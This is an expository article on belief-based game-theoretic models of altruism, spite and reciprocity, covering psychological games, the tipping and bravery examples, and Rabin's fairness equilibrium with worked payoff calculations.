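# Belief-based models of altruism, spite and reciprocity, and their use in experiments and in efficiency analysis

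## Games, material payoffs and beliefs about other players

In belief-based models of altruism, spite and reciprocity, how much people care about someone's welfare depends on what they believe about that person. Most economic models assume that people care only about their own income. In laboratory experiments, however, people regularly give up money to help strangers who treat them well and to hurt strangers who treat them badly. The best-known belief-based models are the psychological games of John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989), the fairness equilibrium of Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), and the altruistic and spiteful types of Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998).

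Computer scientists who study equilibria ask how much a group loses when each member pursues their own aims. They usually measure this loss with the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. When they allow for altruism, they tend to give each player a fixed concern for others. Some of them have judged belief-based models well suited to experiments but less directly suited to their own kind of analysis. Whether they are right depends on how the models work.

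### Games and equilibrium

A game is any situation in which a person's best choice depends on what other people will do. The people in it are the players. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to choose.

A player's material payoff is what the player receives in money or goods. A player's utility covers everything the player cares about, which may include other people's payoffs. For a selfish player, the two coincide. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) uses "payoff" only for material payoffs. The distinction matters because game theory does not assume selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two saints who each want to feed the children of a different city, and who can end up in the same dilemma as two thieves.

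The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the material payoffs in Rabin's version, with player 1's payoff listed first. X is a positive number that sets the size of the stakes.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4X, 4X | 0, 6X |
| Player 1 defects | 6X, 0 | X, X |

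A selfish player defects, because defecting brings 6X instead of 4X against a cooperator and X instead of nothing against a defector. Two selfish players therefore get X each, although they would get 4X each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium if the players are selfish. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This definition implicitly assumes that players have correct beliefs about how the others will play, since each player best-responds to what the others actually do.

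The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each player holds some tokens and may put any number of them into a common pool, and each token in the pool pays a fixed amount to every member of the group. In one design that Levine analyses, the group has four members and a token pays 0.75 to each, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.75 while the group as a whole receives 3. Selfish players would contribute nothing, but Rabin cites a survey of one-shot experiments in which contributions were mostly between 40 and 60 percent of the level that would be best for the group.

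### Games played in turns

When players move one after another and see all earlier moves, one can solve the game by backward induction. This means working out what the last mover would do at each point, then what the player before would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is a best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium is more permissive because it allows a player's behaviour to depend on a threat that the opponent would have no reason to carry out.

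In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest amount possible. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that the vast majority of actual offers lie between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and that responders reject offers below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. The rejections are stronger evidence against selfishness than the offers, because a generous proposer might be afraid of rejection, while a responder who turns down money in a one-shot game has no selfish reason to do so.

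In the trust game, an investor and a trustee start with equal sums. The investor sends some of theirs to the trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns any amount they choose. A selfish trustee would return nothing, and a selfish investor who expects this would send nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that investors send about half on average and that trustees return roughly the amount sent before tripling, so investors roughly break even.

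In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. In the four-move version whose data Levine uses, the first player can take $0.40 at once and leave the other $0.10. Each pass doubles the pot, and if neither player ever takes, the first ends with $6.40 and the second with $1.60. By backward induction, selfish players end the game at the first move. At the last move, the second player would take $3.20 rather than pass and get $1.60. Knowing that, the first player would take $1.60 one move earlier rather than be left with $0.80, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. The players therefore share $0.50, although they would have shared $8.00 if both had always passed.

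### When players do not know whom they face

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people do not play the game as backward induction predicts, with the first player taking immediately. They explored an explanation in which most players are selfish but think there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist who will pass even at the end. A selfish player can then gain by passing early. At the first player's last move, taking yields a sure $1.60, while passing yields $6.40 if the opponent passes too and $0.80 otherwise. A selfish player therefore does better on average by passing if the chance of a final pass exceeds one in seven.

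In a game of this sort, each player has a private type, which is a fixed trait that only that player knows. Here the trait is how much the player cares about the opponent. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to solve such games. The players know how common each type is in the population, and each chooses what is best on average against the mix of types they may face.

If players also move in turns, their behaviour gives evidence about their types. Someone who has passed twice in the centipede game is more likely to be an altruist than someone drawn at random. The matching solution concept, sequential equilibrium, requires that every choice be optimal given the player's current beliefs, and that players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, given how each type actually plays.

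In McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation, a selfish player always wants money, and beliefs about the opponent's character matter only for predicting the opponent's next move. In the belief-based models, those beliefs can also change what the player wants.

### A fixed weight on other people's payoffs

There is a simpler way to put concern for others into a game, and it needs no such step. Add up the player's own material payoff and the other players' payoffs, with a constant weight on the latter:

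utility = own payoff + a × (sum of the others' payoffs)

Levine credits this linear form to John Ledyard, among others. A positive weight a makes the player an altruist, zero makes them selfish, and a negative weight makes them spiteful, meaning that they will give up some of their own payoff to reduce someone else's. This is fixed-weight altruism, because the player's weight stays the same whatever the others do. Fehr and Schmidt likewise define altruism as unconditional kindness, which is not a response to a favour received, and treat spite as its negative counterpart.

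The fixed weight is attractive because it requires no other change to game theory. One replaces each material payoff in the table with the weighted sum and looks for Nash equilibria as before. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore count altruism among the motives that traditional tools can handle.

Putting a weight on other players' payoffs also explains some of the behaviour above. In the public goods game with four players and a return of 0.75, contributing a token lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.25 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 2.25, so anyone with a weight above one ninth contributes. In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder with weight a on the proposer's payoff rejects an offer of $2 if 2 + 8a is negative, that is, if a is below minus one quarter.

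Those two results conflict, because contributions call for altruists and rejections call for fairly spiteful people. A population could contain both, with each person placing their own fixed weight on other players' payoffs. Levine starts from this idea but proves that even a mixture of fixed weights cannot fit the ultimatum data. The trust game poses a different problem. Returning a dollar costs the trustee a dollar and gives the investor a dollar, so a trustee who places a weight below one on the investor's payoff should keep everything.

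### Why a fixed weight cannot make cooperation conditional

Rabin's objection concerns a single person and does not depend on how the weights vary across a population. People often cooperate only if they think others will. Rabin reads the public goods experiments as showing that people become much less willing to contribute when they believe others are not doing their fair share. A model of the prisoner's dilemma should therefore allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria between the same two people, depending on what they expect of each other.

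In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, a player who puts weight a on the other player's payoff will cooperate with someone who cooperates if a is at least one half. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff from 6X to 4X and raises the other's from 0 to 4X, so 4a must be at least 2. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff from X to 0 and raises the other's from X to 6X, so a must be at least one fifth.

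A player whose weight on the other player's payoff is below one fifth always defects, and one whose weight is above one half always cooperates. In between, the player perversely defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, because helping a defector means giving up less. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a defector, so no weight produces the ordinary pattern of cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

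The argument from Rabin's numbers extends to any dilemma in which helping a defector gives the other player at least as much per unit of cost as helping a cooperator. It fails if, for example, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Helping a cooperator then costs 1 and gives 4, while helping a defector costs 2 and gives 3, so a player who puts a weight of one half on the other's payoff would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The condition always holds in the standard public goods game, because a token costs its owner the same amount and gives the others the same amount whatever they contribute. A fixed-weight altruist's contribution in that game therefore does not depend on what others contribute, but there is strong evidence that people's contributions do.

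The weight must therefore respond to something, though not necessarily to a belief. Fehr and Schmidt discuss inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. It can lead a player to prefer 4X each to getting 6X while the other gets 0, and also to prefer X each to getting 0 while the other gets 6X. These preferences depend only on the distribution of money, and they produce conditional cooperation.

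Rabin argues for going beyond outcomes because people also care about motives. Suppose the other player is forced to cooperate. The possible payoffs are the same as when the other player chooses to cooperate, but most people would feel less gratitude if the help was forced. Rabin cites psychological experiments in which people judged others' fairness partly by their motives, but concedes that the effect was less extreme than Rabin's model implies.

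### Beliefs about actions and beliefs about beliefs

Players form beliefs about each other's motives and expectations, and some of these beliefs are about other beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a passenger who takes a taxi in a foreign country and will never meet the driver again. A selfish passenger would leave no tip, but this one feels guilty about letting people down, so she tips exactly what she believes the driver expects.

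A driver who expects a $5 tip holds a first-order belief, which is a belief about what another person will do. The passenger's belief about what the driver expects is a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another person believes. If she thinks the driver expects $5, she leaves $5. If she has read in a guidebook that drivers there expect nothing, she leaves nothing and feels fine about it. Her character and the material payoffs of every possible tip are the same in both cases, so her best choice changes only because her second-order belief does.

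The models differ in what the relevant beliefs are about. In the psychological games of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, utility can depend directly on expectations, including other people's. Rabin uses their framework for beliefs about intentions. To judge whether an opponent is being kind, a player needs a first-order belief about what the opponent is doing and a second-order belief about what the opponent thinks the player is doing. The second-order belief matters because defecting against someone you expect to defect is a different act from defecting against someone you expect to cooperate.

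Players in Levine's model care about "whether their opponents are nice people", which they infer from how the opponents play. Fehr and Schmidt distinguish this model from Rabin's on technical grounds. Levine treats an opponent's character as a fixed private type, so he can use ordinary games and sequential equilibrium, whereas preferences that depend on intentions, as in Rabin's model, require psychological games.

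## Payoffs that depend on beliefs: the psychological games of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti

In an ordinary game, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends. In *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (1989), Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti let utility also depend on what the player believed when play began.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, describe the 1989 framework as a change in the inputs of the utility function. An ordinary utility function has the form u(z), where z is the way the game ends. That framework uses u(z, b), where b is everything the player initially believes about the other players' strategies and beliefs.

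### What the beliefs contain

The symbol b stands for an infinite list of beliefs. The first, called a first-order belief, assigns probabilities to the other players' strategies. The second assigns probabilities to combinations of the others' strategies and their first-order beliefs, the third adds their second-order beliefs, and so on.

Strategies therefore appear again in every entry. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Expectation vs. Reality* that this lets a player believe the opponent's strategy and expectations are correlated. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player might think the opponent is equally likely to expect cooperation and cooperate, or to expect defection and defect. Recording only that the opponent has an even chance of cooperating and an even chance of expecting cooperation would lose this link.

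The repetition means the entries could contradict one another, so the framework requires beliefs to be coherent. The probabilities that the second entry implies for the others' strategies must match those in the first entry, and each later entry must likewise agree with the one before it. Each player must also believe that the others' beliefs are coherent, that the others believe the same about their opponents, and so on.

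Many motives need only the first few levels of belief. The passenger who tips what she thinks the driver expects uses only a second-order belief. But Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a case that needs every level. Suppose two people each care about their own feelings, such as guilt, plus a fraction of the other's total utility. Each person's utility then contains the other's, which contains their own, and so on. To evaluate an outcome, Ann has to estimate Ben's guilt, then Ben's estimate of her guilt, then Ben's estimate of her estimate of his guilt, and so on. Each round adds a level of belief and multiplies by the fraction, so later rounds matter less but always have some effect.

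In the 1989 framework, the only beliefs that can affect a player's utility are also their own. Someone who dislikes disappointing a friend therefore reacts to their own estimate of what the friend expects. The restriction does not affect behaviour in a case like this, because the person has to act on that estimate anyway.

### Psychological Nash equilibrium

A psychological Nash equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet two conditions:

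- All beliefs are correct. Each player is certain of the strategies the others actually use, certain that the others are certain of everyone's strategies, and so on through every order.
- Given these beliefs, no player could get a higher utility by changing only their own strategy.

We check the second condition with beliefs held fixed. If a player considers an unexpected action, the payoff from that action depends on what everyone expected beforehand.

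Beliefs have to be correct in equilibrium, so only one set of beliefs goes with any given set of strategies. This makes equilibria much easier to check than one might expect from the infinite lists of beliefs. One picks a set of strategies, works out the utilities assuming everyone expects those strategies, and checks whether any player would gain by deviating.

*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) restates the bravery game, one of the examples from 1989. A man chooses between a bold and a timid action in front of his friends. He would rather be timid, but he does not want to disappoint friends who expect him to be bold. His utility is 2 − q if he is bold and 3(1 − q) if he is timid, where q is his estimate of the probability his friends assign to his being bold.

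| q | Utility if bold | Utility if timid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

He prefers to be bold if q is above one half. In one equilibrium everyone expects him to be timid and he is, and in another everyone expects him to be bold and he is. In a third, he is bold with probability one half, his friends know this, and he is indifferent between the two actions.

The man gets 3 in the timid equilibrium and only 1 in the bold one. Although he is the only person with a decision to make, he cannot escape the bold equilibrium by being timid, because his friends would still have expected boldness and he would get 0. In an ordinary game with a single decision-maker, by contrast, every equilibrium gives that person the highest utility available, so all equilibria are equally good for them. The friends prefer the bold equilibrium, where they get 4 rather than 1, because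 they like him to be bold and like to think of him as bold.

In the confidence game, also from 1989, the beliefs of a player who has no move affect the result. Player 1 submits a proposal, which goes to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Whoever receives it accepts or rejects it. Let c be player 1's estimate of the probability of acceptance.

- Player 1 gets 1 + 2c if the proposal succeeds and −8c if it fails, so confidence makes success sweeter and failure much more painful.
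- Player 2, on receiving the proposal, gets 1 from rejecting it and six times their own estimate of c from accepting it.
- Player 3 gets 1 from receiving the proposal and rejecting it, and nothing otherwise.

Player 3 always rejects. If player 2 accepts with probability p, the proposal succeeds with probability p/2, and since beliefs must be correct, c also equals p/2. Accepting then gives player 2 a utility of 3p, compared with 1 for rejecting. This leaves three equilibria. Player 1's expected utility is 0 if player 2 never accepts, −1 if player 2 always accepts, and −8/9 if player 2 accepts with probability one third. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, the equilibrium in which the proposal is most likely to succeed is also the worst for player 1, who is confident and then faces certain rejection half the time.

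### When an equilibrium exists

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that if utilities are continuous in beliefs, a psychological game with finitely many players and actions has at least one psychological Nash equilibrium, possibly in randomised strategies. Continuity means that utility does not jump when beliefs change slightly.

The argument is close to the standard one for ordinary games. If everyone believes that a given set of strategies will be played, beliefs are fixed and what remains is an ordinary game, in which each player has a set of best responses. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses in the game they generate. By a fixed-point theorem, such strategies exist if the limit of a sequence of best responses is always a best response too. Ordinary games meet this condition automatically, because expected utility changes gradually as the probabilities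 change. In a psychological game, a change in strategies also changes beliefs, and hence utilities, so the argument would fail if utilities could jump when beliefs change slightly.

Bjorndahl and colleagues give an example with such a jump. A player chooses left or right, and her opponent only forms expectations. She wants to go left if her opponent thinks there is any chance that she will go right, and she wants to go right if her opponent is certain that she will go left. If she always goes left, her opponent is certain of this, and she would do better by going right. If she goes right with any positive probability, her opponent knows this, and she would do better by always going left. No strategy is an equilibrium, even with randomisation, because her preference switches from left to right only when her opponent's belief that she will go left reaches exactly 100 percent.

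An equilibrium does exist if the same wish is modelled more smoothly, with her utility equal to the probability her opponent had assigned to the action she does not take. If she goes left more than half the time, her opponent expects this in equilibrium, so right is more surprising and she would rather go right. The same argument applies with left and right swapped, so in the only equilibrium she chooses each with probability one half. Someone deciding alone with ordinary preferences never does better by randomising than by choosing one of the best actions outright. Here she has to randomise, because if her opponent were sure of her choice, she would prefer to surprise them with the other action.

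### The tipping example

Battigalli and Dufwenberg turn the taxi passenger's guilt into a formula that fits the 1989 framework. Let w be her wealth before tipping, m her tip, and μ the tip that she believes the driver expects. Her utility is

w − m − 2 × max(μ − m, 0)

The last term is her guilt, which is zero if she tips at least as much as she thinks the driver expects, and twice the shortfall otherwise.

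Each dollar she adds to her tip, up to μ, costs her one and removes two units of guilt, for a net gain of one. Any dollar beyond μ costs her one and removes no guilt, so her best tip is m = μ.

This is a complete answer if we know μ, as when the passenger has read in a guidebook what drivers expect. Equilibrium requires only that the driver's expectation be correct and that the passenger know what it is. This means that μ must equal m, but it does not determine μ. Whatever tip the driver expects, the passenger will leave it if she knows this, so every feasible tip is an equilibrium. If she has $20 and tips in whole dollars, there are 21 equilibria. Her utility is 20 in the equilibrium where she tips nothing and 0 in the one where she tips everything, and she feels no guilt in any of them.

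If she did not feel guilt, her utility would be w − m and she would tip nothing, so the many equilibria come entirely from the belief term. The bravery game has several equilibria for a similar reason. An expectation gives the player a reason to do the expected thing, and doing it makes the expectation correct. A single decision-maker is enough in the tipping example because her action has to match an expectation about that same action. In many ordinary games with several equilibria, two people have to match each other's actions, as when two drivers must both keep left or both keep right.

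A player who wants to surprise people has less reason to take an action the more others expect it, and the smooth version of that game has only one equilibrium. So we should expect many equilibria mainly when people want to live up to expectations, as with guilt and trust.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues show that multiple equilibria can arise even without any such motive. In their example, one player is indifferent between two actions, while the other has no move but has a utility that depends on how likely they expect each action to be. Any strategy of the indifferent player is an equilibrium, and the players' total utility ranges from about −0.49 to 1. In the best equilibrium, the indifferent player chooses the first action with probability 0.45. In an ordinary game with one active player who is indifferent, some unrandomised choice would do at least as well as any randomised one.

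This multiplicity limits what the model can predict. The passenger's tip should equal what she thinks the driver expects, but the model does not determine that amount, so tips alone could never refute it. To test it, one would also have to find out what passengers think drivers expect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also see little reason to think that people coordinate on an equilibrium more easily in psychological games than in ordinary ones, and they suspect that equilibrium may be too strong an assumption.

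### How this differs from private types

Games with private types also involve beliefs about beliefs, and they can represent some belief-dependent emotions. Bjorndahl and colleagues give the example of a student who is asked a yes/no question in class and has no idea which answer is right. She can guess or pass. Passing gives her a payoff of −2, and a correct answer gives her 5. A wrong answer gives her −5 if her classmate does not know the answer either, but −15 if he does, because then she is embarrassed. If she thinks that he does not know, guessing gives her 0 on average, so she should guess. If she thinks that he does know, guessing gives her −5 on average, so she should pass.

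Her best choice depends on what she believes about her classmate's beliefs, but an ordinary game with private types can still represent the situation. Her classmate's belief is about the correct answer, which is a fixed fact, so a modeler can specify that answer, and who knows what about it, before asking how anyone will play.

The passenger's case is different because the driver's belief is about her choice. Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain that one can write utilities in both games with private types and psychological games as functions of how the game ends and of hierarchies of beliefs. With private types, the beliefs concern things like abilities and tastes, and the modeller fixes them in advance, whereas in a psychological game they concern strategies, and the equilibrium determines them. We therefore can't say how much utility a $5 tip gives the passenger until we know which equilibrium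 she and the driver are in. If she has $20, her utility from tipping $5 is 15 if the driver expects $5 and 5 if the driver expects $10.

A game with private types cannot represent a wish to surprise someone either. Its possible states of the world include facts like the correct answer but not the players' actions, so types cannot include beliefs about actions. Bjorndahl and colleagues address this by giving each player an intended action as well as an actual one. Other players have beliefs about the intended action, and utility may depend on both. In equilibrium, players do what they intended, and one checks whether they would want to deviate by comparing the intended action with every alternative. The psychological Nash equilibria of 1989 correspond to the equilibria in which each player's intention is the same for all of that player's types.

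### Choosing beliefs

Kolpin (1992), in *Equilibrium refinement in psychological games*, took a different approach to the same games by modeling players as choosing their beliefs. Beliefs then more closely resemble strategies, which game theory already has methods to analyze.

It cannot mean that people believe whatever they like, because a passenger who could freely choose μ would choose to believe that the driver expects nothing, tip nothing and feel fine. Without the requirement that equilibrium beliefs be correct, something else has to push beliefs towards accuracy.

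In the tipping game, one simple way to do this is to have the driver choose a number e, his expected tip, and to let his utility fall with the square of the difference between e and the actual tip. Replacing μ with e in the passenger's utility then gives an ordinary two-player game. Kolpin's own construction may differ in detail. The driver does best to set e equal to the tip he will get, and the passenger does best to tip e, so every feasible tip is again a Nash equilibrium. The drawback is that the driver's incentive is artificial, since real drivers are not rewarded for accurate guesses.

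Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel offer another reformulation. In their simultaneous-move games, a player's preferences over material outcomes depend directly on the probabilities with which players choose their actions in equilibrium. Beliefs need not appear separately, because in equilibrium they are correct.

### What the framework leaves open

The 1989 framework provides a way to analyse a game once someone has specified how beliefs affect utility, but it contains no theory of which emotions people have or how strong they are. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, say that psychological game theory offers "little guidance" on how to model specific motivations. Attanasi and Nagel (2008), in *A Survey of Psychological Games*, cite Jon Elster's list of emotions that beliefs trigger, which includes anger, shame, pride, envy, regret and indignation,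 and note that economists had modelled only a limited range of them.

The modeller chose the number 2 in the passenger's utility function. Suppose we replace it with θ. Below the expected tip, another dollar costs her one unit of utility and reduces her guilt by θ units. If θ is greater than 1, every feasible tip is still an equilibrium. If θ is less than 1, the reduction in guilt is worth less to her than the dollar, so she tips nothing, whatever the driver expects, and a tip of zero is the only equilibrium. A small change in θ near 1 can therefore determine whether the model allows any feasible tip or predicts zero.

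The modeller also has to decide what people compare an outcome with. The passenger compares her tip with what the driver expects, but she might instead compare it with what other passengers leave or with what she thinks a fair driver would ask for. The framework allows any of these, as well as unrealistic motives, and the existence theorem covers all of them as long as utility is continuous. The framework uses only the beliefs that players hold before the game starts, which is a limitation when players move in turns. Rabin specified the emotion, its strength and the standard of comparison for one motive, the wish to return kindness and unkindness.

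## Returning kindness and unkindness: Rabin's fairness equilibrium

Rabin built his model around three regularities in people's behaviour:

- They will give up some of their own material payoff to help someone who is being kind.
- They will also give some up to hurt someone who is being unkind.
- Both motives affect behaviour more when acting on them costs less.

Contributions in public goods experiments are evidence that people reward kindness, and rejected offers in the ultimatum game are evidence that they punish unkindness. There was less evidence that people become less willing to do either as the cost to them rises. Rabin cites a 1970 experiment that partly confirmed this and otherwise relies on the intuition that most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

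Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti analysed games whose utilities already contained emotions. Rabin instead uses a single rule to turn an ordinary table of material payoffs into a psychological game. The rule applies to every game with two players and finitely many actions, so the modeller cannot tailor the emotions to each case.

### The kindness function

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to take a particular action. Each of player 1's actions would then give player 2 some payoff. Player 1's kindness depends on how the payoff player 1 gives compares with the others player 1 could have given.

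The benchmark is the equitable payoff. To find it, discard player 1's wasteful options, meaning those for which another option would give one player more and the other no less. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest payoff that the remaining options would give player 2. Then

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The denominator covers all of player 1's options, including the wasteful ones. If every option gives player 2 the same payoff, kindness is zero.

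For example, suppose player 1 can choose among the payoff pairs (2, 8), (5, 4) and (0, 0), with their own payoff listed first. The last option is wasteful, so it is excluded from the equitable payoff, which is 6, halfway between 8 and 4. Giving player 2 a payoff of 8 has a kindness of (8 − 6)/8 = 1/4, giving 4 has a kindness of −1/4, and giving nothing has a kindness of −3/4.

Kindness always lies between −1 and 1/2. Only a wasteful option can score below −1/2, so the lowest scores go to people who hurt someone without gaining anything.

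Player 1 judges player 2 by the same formula. The second-order belief enters here, because what player 2 expects player 1 to do determines what player 2 thinks each option would give player 1. The result is player 1's perceived kindness, and player 1's utility is

material payoff + perceived kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Being kind in return raises a player's utility when perceived kindness is positive, and being unkind raises it when perceived kindness is negative. The 1 in the formula ensures that a player who feels badly treated never has utility above their material payoff, however much they retaliate. It does not affect anyone's choice, because players cannot change how kindly they believe the other is treating them.

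A fairness equilibrium is a psychological Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, so both players' beliefs are correct.

Kindness is a ratio, so multiplying all material payoffs by X leaves it unchanged. The emotional part of utility always lies between −3/2 and 3/4, while the material part grows with X, so fairness matters less in the model at higher stakes. Rabin does not specify the units of X, so a cutoff such as X = 1/4 does not correspond to any particular sum of money.

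### A hostile equilibrium in the battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers opera and player 2 prefers boxing. They choose simultaneously, and the material payoffs are:

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: opera | 2X, X | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: boxing | 0, 0 | X, 2X |

Suppose it is common knowledge that player 1 will go to the opera and player 2 to the boxing. If player 2 went to the opera instead, player 1 would get 2X and player 2 would get X. Going to the boxing is wasteful because it leaves both with nothing. Player 1's equitable payoff is therefore 2X, and player 2's kindness is (0 − 2X)/2X = −1. By the same reasoning, player 1's kindness is also −1.

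Player 1 now compares two utilities:

- Opera gives 0 − 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.
- Boxing gives X − 1 × (1 + 0) = X − 1.

Joining player 2 at the boxing has a kindness of only 0, because it is also materially better for player 1. Player 1 stays at the opera if X is at most 1, and by the same calculation player 2 stays at the boxing. Each then gives up material payoff to lower the other's.

The opposite mismatch, in which each person goes to the event the other prefers, can also be a fairness equilibrium, but only at lower stakes, because each player could get 2X by switching. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, put the limit at X = 1/2. Going to the same event is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, because neither player is then being kind or unkind to the other, so both follow their material interests.

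### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating helps the other player at one's own expense, so neither option is wasteful. A player facing a cooperator can give them 4X by cooperating or nothing by defecting. The equitable payoff is 2X, and the two options have kindness 1/2 and −1/2. A player facing a defector can give them 6X or X. The equitable payoff is then 3.5X, but the kindness scores are again 1/2 and −1/2. Player 1's utilities are therefore:

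| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4X + 3/4 | −3/4 |
| Player 1 defects | 6X + 1/4 | X − 1/4 |

If player 2 defects, player 1 prefers to defect whatever X is, so mutual defection is always a fairness equilibrium. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 is willing to cooperate if 4X + 3/4 is at least 6X + 1/4, that is, if X is at most 1/4. When X is this small, the same two people can both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they expect of each other.

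A player with a fixed weight on the other's payoff cannot behave like this in Rabin's version of the dilemma. The difference is that his utility function makes the weight depend on how the other player behaves. Raising the other's payoff by one unit raises own kindness by one divided by the range of payoffs one could give, so a player acts as if the weight were

perceived kindness / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

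In mutual cooperation the weight is (1/2)/(4X) = 1/(8X). Cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of at least 1/2, which again gives the cutoff X = 1/4. In mutual defection the weight is −1/(10X), so the same person acts altruistically in one equilibrium and spitefully in the other.

Oddly, the table also gives player 1 an emotional bonus of 1/4 for defecting against a cooperator. More generally, a player in the model who is being mean is happier the nicer the victim is. Rabin, who credits Lones Smith with noticing this, concedes that such a player is more likely to feel guilty.

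### Why changing the payoffs is not enough

The utilities in the prisoner's dilemma table depend only on the two players' actions, so in that game one could replace the material payoffs with these utilities and look for ordinary Nash equilibria. Beliefs drop out because the kindness function gives a defector −1/2 whether or not they expected the other player to cooperate, although many people would think it worse to exploit a cooperator.

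The battle of the sexes does not allow this. Take X = 1/2 and suppose that player 2 goes to the boxing:

- In the hostile equilibrium, player 1 gets 0 from opera and −1/2 from boxing.
- In the equilibrium where both go to the boxing, player 1 gets 0 from opera and 1/2 from boxing.

Player 2's action and player 1's options are the same in both cases, but player 1 strictly prefers opera in one and boxing in the other. No table that assigns a single number to each pair of actions can produce both preferences. The cases differ in player 1's second-order belief, which is what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1 to do. Player 2's choice of boxing is friendly enough if player 2 expects to meet player 1 there, but spiteful if player 2 expects player 1 to be at the opera.

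Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, considers an ordinary game in which both players get 3 whenever they end up at different events. These payoffs make the hostile outcome an equilibrium, but the players would also enjoy revenge when they missed each other by mistake. Going to the boxing together would also no longer be an equilibrium.

However, Baumann (2025) proves in *Analysis of the Sadism-Egoism-Altruism Model and Comparison of it to Related Models* that every fairness equilibrium without randomisation is also a Nash equilibrium for some pair of fixed weights, which may differ between equilibria. In the hostile equilibrium at X = 1/2, this holds if each player puts a weight of −1 on the other's payoff. But with these weights, player 1 would not want to join player 2 at the boxing even if player 2 expected it. A researcher therefore cannot tell Rabin's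 preferences from fixed altruism or spite by observing one outcome in one game, and needs observations from different equilibria or different stakes.

### Small stakes and large stakes

Rabin proves five general propositions about which outcomes can be fairness equilibria, and they rely on two definitions. In a mutual-max outcome, each player gives the other the highest payoff possible given what the other is doing, and in a mutual-min outcome, the lowest. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a mutual-max outcome and mutual defection is a mutual-min outcome.

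Any Nash equilibrium of the material game that is also a mutual-max or mutual-min outcome is a fairness equilibrium, at any stakes (Proposition 1). In the mutual-max case, neither player is unkind, so neither has a reason to hurt the other, and the choice that is materially best for each player is also best for the other. In the mutual-min case, neither player is kind, and each hurts the other by pursuing their own interests.

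In a fairness equilibrium, either both players are kind or neither is (Proposition 2). Being kind means giving up some material payoff for the other player's benefit. A player who does not feel kindly treated has no reason to do that and would take the higher material payoff instead. An altruist cooperating with a selfish defector can be an equilibrium when players put fixed weights on each other's payoffs, but it can never be a fairness equilibrium.

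Propositions 3 and 4 concern small stakes. A mutual-max outcome in which both players are strictly kind, or a mutual-min outcome in which both are strictly unkind, is a fairness equilibrium once X is small enough. The only other fairness equilibria at small stakes are certain Nash equilibria in which one player cannot lower the other's payoff.

Proposition 5 shows that when the stakes, X, are large enough, a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching, is a fairness equilibrium, while an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium is not a fairness equilibrium.

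The game of chicken shows how much the size of the stakes can matter. Two players each choose whether to dare or back down. Each gets −2X if both dare and X if both back down. If only one dares, that player gets 2X and the other gets 0. The two Nash equilibria without randomisation are the outcomes in which only one player dares.

Suppose that player 1 dares and player 2 backs down. Player 1 could have given player 2 a payoff of X but gives 0, so player 1's kindness is −1/2. Player 2's utility from backing down is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Daring would reduce player 2's material payoff to −2X but hurt player 1 as much as possible, for a utility of −2X − 1/2 × (1 − 1) = −2X. If X is below 1/4, player 2 therefore prefers to dare, and neither Nash equilibrium is a fairness equilibrium. Mutual daring and mutual backing down are both fairness equilibria for X up to 1/2, although neither is a Nash equilibrium.

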